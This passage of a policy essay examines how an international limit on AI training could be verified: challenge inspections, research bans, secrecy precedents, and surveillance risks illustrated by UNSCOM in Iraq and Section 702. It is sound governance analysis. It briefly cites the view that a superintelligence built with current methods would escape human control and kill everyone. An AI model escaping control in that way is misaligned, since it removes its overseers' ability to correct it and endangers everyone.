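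Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a state would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single state a veto over inspections. An earlier version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, required only a majority of a 15-member council. The later version may be easier for the United States and China to accept, but it would be least useful for inspecting them.

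Even 24 hours would be long enough for a group to delete its code and burn its notes. Scher also proposes search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. He expects researchers to keep written records because their work is hard to do without them. Such a warrant could cover a researcher's home and personal computer, so the ban would not keep inspectors out of every home.

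### When AI systems do the research

Every method that relies on people becomes weaker as AI systems take over research. Scher writes that AI companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and that AI may do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. The number of skilled people, which MIRI estimates at thousands or tens of thousands, would then no longer limit the number of possible violators. One person with the weights of a capable model and some unmonitored chips could run a research project.

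If 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could produce 10,000 tokens a second with such a model, and each copy needed 50 to work, the owner could run 200 copies at once. Unlike human researchers, the copies would not defect or tell friends about the project. They would still need chips for their experiments, which is why Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

Inspectors could respond by having software scan users' prompts and the models' answers at monitored sites for forbidden research. AI companies already screen conversations for some dangerous uses, but proving to a foreign inspector that they screen every conversation would be much harder. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers, but it would still subject users' conversations to screening that a limit on training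 alone does not require.

The alternative is to keep such models from existing or spreading. Scher suggests, for example, that rules could cap coding data at 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the most a model can do, and neither rule would help if developers released a capable model before the treaty.

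### Secrecy over nuclear research, inventions and encryption

Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The 1954 version of the Act relaxed the test for releasing such information, from whether publication would harm national security to whether publication posed an "undue risk" (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

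The rule has had one major test in court. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

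Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb in one country. Soviet spies obtained American designs in the 1940s, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The number is small largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Chips limit AI development in the same way, but only for as long as training needs many of them.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies order inventors not to publish, or even use, what they describe in a patent application. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of such orders on encryption over the decades. In 1978, one barred George Davida, a computer scientist at a university in Wisconsin, from discussing his own device. The government withdrew the order within months after he and his university protested.

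Encryption code caused a longer dispute. Until 1996, US export rules classed strong encryption software as a military item, and putting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's code as a printed book, which the rules did not restrict.

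Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects code as speech.

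These cases suggest that an American ban on publishing training methods would face a serious challenge in court. They are weaker evidence that a ban would fail in practice. The encryption rules bound only Americans. Programmers elsewhere could write the same software, and anyone could run it on an ordinary computer. An AI treaty, by contrast, would bind many countries, and the largest training runs would still need monitored chips.

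### The Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. It then expanded its weapons programme, much of it within Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it.

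Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the programme. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that the work was for weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

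The history supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, since insiders revealed what satellites and diplomats had not, but it also shows how long a government can keep people quiet. Tens of thousands worked in the programme. If the average was 20,000, they worked about 280,000 person-years between 1975, when the treaty took effect, and Pasechnik's defection. At one defection per 280,000 person-years, a project of 100 people would stay hidden for 2,800 years on average. This estimate is too pessimistic for countries whose citizens can travel freely, and most Soviet staff knew only their own part of the work. It may be about right for a closed state with a small, loyal team.

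### Costs to researchers and to households

Watching 50,000 researchers would involve far fewer people than monitoring the 100 million computers in American homes. But researchers would find it harder to escape, because they can't give up what they know the way someone who objects to monitoring software can sell the computer. Officials might follow their careers for as long as the treaty lasts.

A research ban restricts free expression more than any limit on hardware does. A rule against teaching or publishing a method also affects students and readers, including critics who want to check whether the method is as dangerous as the government claims. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest that states begin with limits on publication and funding. Withdrawing grants would be easier to defend than banning publication,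 and it would probably stop many academics, because they need the money.

For universities, the boundary between banned and permitted research may do more harm than the ban itself. Scher admits that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A study of why models make mistakes, for example, may show how to train better ones. Cautious researchers would probably avoid such topics, and some of the lost work would have made AI safer. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, still list as open questions the downsides of keeping AI methods secret and what anyone could do after a secret leaks.

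A narrow ban seems less intrusive than software on every home computer, particularly if governments rely on funding rules, code review at large sites and voluntary reports. That changes if "researcher" comes to mean anyone with basic knowledge of AI, because officials would then be watching millions of people, many of whom program at home.

None of these checks can detect an idea worked out on paper. They would probably also miss three friends who test a method on a few gaming cards and tell nobody, or a laboratory that presents general research as work on medical diagnosis. If the friends published their method, inspectors would learn of it at the same time as everyone else. The inspectors could keep it off the approved list for large runs, but they could not stop people from trying it at home.

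## Abuse of inspection powers, and the safeguards against it

Officials who enter data centres, question researchers or search homes to enforce a limit on AI could use the same powers for other purposes. In 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* set off a public dispute about this risk. Critics said the plan would create a surveillance state, while supporters replied that it would require little more than ordinary industrial regulation.

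### Industrial regulation or a surveillance state

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes a rule's direct effects from its indirect ones. A ban on cocaine directly keeps people from buying it, and indirectly leads to police raids and drug cartels. He expects the direct effect of *Plan A* to be slightly more expensive chips, and sees no reason why extra paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies should have far worse indirect effects than paperwork in other industries. He compares it to the rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. These rules annoy doctors and patients and occasionally cause severe shortages, but they barely affect anyone else. Alexander has a stake in the plan, since he says in *Introducing Plan A* that it includes some of his writing.

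He also points out that people already accept a lot of monitoring. Banks know whom their customers pay. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI banned the attacker's account, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. *Plan A* would give some consumers more privacy than they have now through "zero data retention", which means an AI company doesn't store their questions or the answers.

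*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on *Plan A*, argues that this protection is limited. The plan would use optical taps to check what data centres are doing. The essay argues that the taps would give governments access to readable copies of almost everything people ask an AI, in a future where businesses and political campaigns rely on AI for advice. By its account, the plan would allow computing equal to 100,000 H100s with zero retention, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with no such protection. If the world used all three allowances, about a millionth of the computing would have zero retention. People could not avoid the taps by running a new model at home, because the plan would stop companies from publishing new models.

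Governments could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan. The plan has elaborate measures to deter a state from leaving the deal but, according to the essay, nothing comparable to stop a state from abandoning zero retention. A commenter argued that this problem applies more widely, because every plan that spreads power has a similar version that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and those governments would prefer that version. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version of any plan, and added that *Plan A* would still work with far more zero-retention computing. If so, verification does not require most of the exposure that worries the critics.

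Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the plan's checks are designed to catch states that break the deal and do little to prevent abuse by the state itself. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that taps would let the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see now. This reply overlooks that a company can challenge a demand for data in court, whereas officials with a tap already in place can extend its use easily and quietly. Krier's objection is weaker against a tap like Cankaya's, which sends out only hashes instead of readable text.

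The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the Fourth Amendment and of the First, which protects free speech. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it hyperbolic to equate limits on compute with authoritarian rule, and observes that most people who do so don't expect superintelligence soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees that the dispute depends on whether superintelligence is expected soon. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to *Plan A* if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he is confident of neither.

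A forecast of superintelligence can justify a large loss of liberty, but it is not evidence that the loss is small. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made much the same point about Alexander's title, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which denies that there is a trade-off.

### What a rule requires at first, and what it may become

Alexander mostly describes the rules as governments would first adopt them, while many critics describe what those rules might become. Both could be right, because few households would notice a register of large data centres, but officials might later extend it to smaller machines or use it for other purposes.

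In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre argues that limits on compute need no "privacy-shattering surveillance", because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate and inspectors would not need access to data or models. Companies would report models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, which takes about 1,000 H100s. But he concedes that as hardware gets faster, the limits would cover ever smaller clusters and perhaps single graphics processors. Better algorithms might also force governments to lower the limits. If governments cut the threshold to a third each year, it would fall from 1,000 H100s to one in 6.3 years, while MIRI's threshold of 16 would fall to one in 2.5 years.

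Evasion can also push a threshold down. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten predicts that manufacturers would design chips just below any limit, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would respond with a much broader rule to prevent a repeat. Part of this has already happened with American export controls. In October 2022 the government restricted sales of the fastest data-centre AI chips to China, and Nvidia made versions with slower links that stayed within the rule. A year later the government extended the rule to those versions and also to the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card with about a third of an H100's rating. The rule covered exports, so it did not put anyone's home at risk of a search.

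A rule's purpose can widen even if its threshold never changes. Software that screens conversations for forbidden research could later search them for political dissent, with little extra work.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a society should do if it discovers a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, and none so far has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, people can make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials such as glass and metal. Governments cannot ban the materials, and punishing a bomber afterwards does not undo the destruction.

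Bostrom suggests that preventing such attacks might require near-total surveillance. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officials would intervene when it found some. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. He does not recommend introducing the system now. He writes that governments might develop it without switching it on, though even that would create a risk that somebody would later activate it.

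One reply is that protection against one catastrophe could cause another. The economist Bryan Caplan had already made this argument in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that a totalitarian world government might last for a very long time, because it would have no foreign rivals and could use new technology to control dissent. He guessed there was a 5% chance of one arising in the next thousand years and surviving for at least another thousand.

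Surveillance might also fail to prevent attacks. If one person in a million would use a home-made nuclear bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 potential attackers. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, and everyone would have lost their privacy.

Bostrom's example does not fit AI training today, because the most capable models take thousands of expensive chips, which governments can control. It would fit better if people could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a gaming computer. Officials could then use his argument to justify monitoring every home.

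### Whether a race concentrates more power

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers, but argue that unrestricted development is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. The AI Futures Project also expects an unprecedented concentration of power if the race continues and the companies succeed in controlling their AI.

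A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let s be the chance that unrestricted development soon produces a superintelligence that its owners control, and q the chance that they would then use it to seize lasting power. The race leads to lasting rule by a few people with probability s × q. An agreement has a chance a of producing such rule through abuse of its own powers, and a chance f of failing, which brings the race back. Ignoring overlaps, the agreement carries less risk if

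a < (1 − f) × s × q.

Suppose q is 40% and f is 25%. If s is 50%, the agreement is safer as long as its own risk of producing lasting authoritarian rule is below 15%. If s is 5%, that risk has to be below 1.5%. So the claim is plausible to someone who expects controllable superintelligence soon, but doubtful otherwise.

The argument fits awkwardly with MIRI's other beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to escape human control and kill everyone, leaving nobody to rule through it. On that view, s is close to zero, and extinction is the main reason for a treaty. The argument about power is more relevant to people who are optimistic about controlling AI.

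An agreement also does no more than postpone the concentration of power unless governments use the delay to spread control of AI. *Plan A* tries to do this by making research public so that other companies can catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. MIRI's draft has no comparable mechanism and gives the United States and China a veto over major decisions.

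Scher and colleagues cite existing American surveillance as a precedent for the monitoring they propose. They discuss specific safeguards in one sentence, which lists multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency. Weapons inspections in Iraq and American intelligence searches show why the details of such safeguards matter.

### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq also hid weapons and records, and UNSCOM came to depend on experts and intelligence from governments.

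To find out what Iraq was hiding, UNSCOM began intercepting the communications of the security units that moved the evidence. Some of these units also protected President Saddam Hussein, so information that helped inspectors find documents could also help a foreign government locate him.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. According to The Washington Post, American intelligence agents worked among the technicians who maintained UNSCOM's remote cameras. They hid equipment in the system that relayed the pictures and used it for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and had used the accusation as an excuse to obstruct them.

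By then the inspections had ended. UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included buildings used by the security services as well as sites linked to weapons. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and UN disarmament inspections did not resume until November 2002. The spying revelations made it harder to revive UNSCOM, so the abuse also hurt other countries that relied on the inspections.

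The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted on giving them nothing in return. MIRI's draft would instead require its technical body to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments.

### American searches of Section 702 data

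Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let the US government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The government had about 292,000 targets in 2024. It also collected the messages of Americans who wrote to those targets, and the FBI could search the collected data for an American's name or email address.

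In the year to November 2021, the FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for information about Americans, more than half of them in a single investigation of foreign hackers. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI employees had looked up crime victims, people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but the Justice Department found sufficient grounds to search for only eight of them.

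Careless design, as well as bad intentions, led to many improper searches. FBI software included Section 702 data in searches unless the employee excluded it. In 2021 the FBI reversed this default and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its count of searches about Americans fell to 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Part of the 2022 drop came from a new counting method, as the old one would have given 204,090 for that year.

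In April 2024 Congress renewed the power for two years. An amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches about Americans failed in the House, 212 to 212. The new law prohibited most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, but it also let the government demand help from service providers other than phone and internet companies if they had access to equipment that carries or stores communications. According to press reports, the government wanted this change after a data-centre company successfully resisted an order. Congress exempted homes, hotels and restaurants.

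### Which safeguard addresses which failure

A law that states a narrow purpose for inspections makes it harder for officials to find new uses for the data. Section 702 allowed collection for "foreign intelligence", a term broad enough to cover most information about another country's foreign policy. An AI law could limit inspectors to checking whether someone had exceeded a stated amount of training compute, whereas a law that let them investigate "dangerous uses of AI" would open every chatbot conversation to inspection.

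A law could set a minimum for the monitoring threshold that only the legislature may change, so that the threshold could not fall to ordinary home computers without a vote. For instance, it could forbid routine monitoring of anyone who owns less than one H100-equivalent. Such a law would also limit what the head of MIRI's technical body could impose on households in an emergency. The drawback is that training methods may improve faster than the legislature acts.

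Inspectors who search a computer for model weights may find evidence of tax fraud or illegal drugs. If prosecutors can use it, the police have a reason to request AI inspections of people they suspect of other crimes. A rule excluding evidence of unrelated offences removes much of that incentive. Legislators would probably make an exception for threats to life, and would have to keep it narrow. The rule should also bar immigration officials, tax authorities and intelligence agencies from using such evidence, because a search can seriously harm a person who never faces a criminal trial.

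Deletion dates limit what a future government, or a thief, can do with old records. If a data centre keeps its users' conversations for 90 days, a break-in exposes about a twentieth as much as it would if the centre kept them for five years. But inspectors who receive a tip after six months can no longer check the records. They could keep the hashes longer, but a hash is of little use for checking work once the operator has deleted the matching data.

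Independent courts guard against searches based on too little evidence. Under Section 702, a special court approved the programme's general rules each year but did not approve each search of the data in advance. It learned of many violations afterwards, from Justice Department reviews. To protect households, a judge would have to approve each search of a home computer in advance and hear from a lawyer who opposed the request. Courts also have to provide a remedy for unlawful searches. In a terrorism case, a federal judge in New York ruled in late 2024 that searches for an American's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

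Courts and legislators can correct abuses only if they know about them. Published error counts show how often inspectors searched the wrong people, and critics used the FBI's figures to press for changes. For an AI limit, governments could publish how many sites and homes officials inspected, how many violations they found, and how many searches broke the rules, without revealing any company's secrets. Someone outside the inspectorate should define and check the numbers, because the FBI's new counting method alone reduced its 2022 figure by about 40%.

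Joint control by rival parties guards against what happened in Iraq, where one country secretly used an international system against another. If both sides control the monitoring equipment, as in Cankaya's design for data centres, neither can easily add a hidden channel. But joint control does not protect citizens from their own governments. The American and Chinese governments could agree that each may read its own citizens' conversations, and neither would have a reason to object. Domestic courts and legislatures have to prevent that, which is much harder in China than in the United States.

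An expiry clause ends powers that have outlived their purpose, unless legislators vote to keep them. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but the expiry dates forced debates in which the programme's critics won some limits. A fixed end date is riskier for the limit on training itself, because a government could stockpile chips and prepare a large training run for the day after. Legislators could instead set early expiry dates for the most intrusive powers, such as searching homes and tracking researchers, and let the chip register continue.

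Buterin suggests a complementary rule for starting restrictions. According to thezvi, he wants both sides of the dispute to agree in advance on events that would make them much more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept because they expect the events never to happen. Thezvi doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they once considered decisive. Legislators could make it more binding by writing the triggers into law, but a superintelligence might arrive before any of them occurred.
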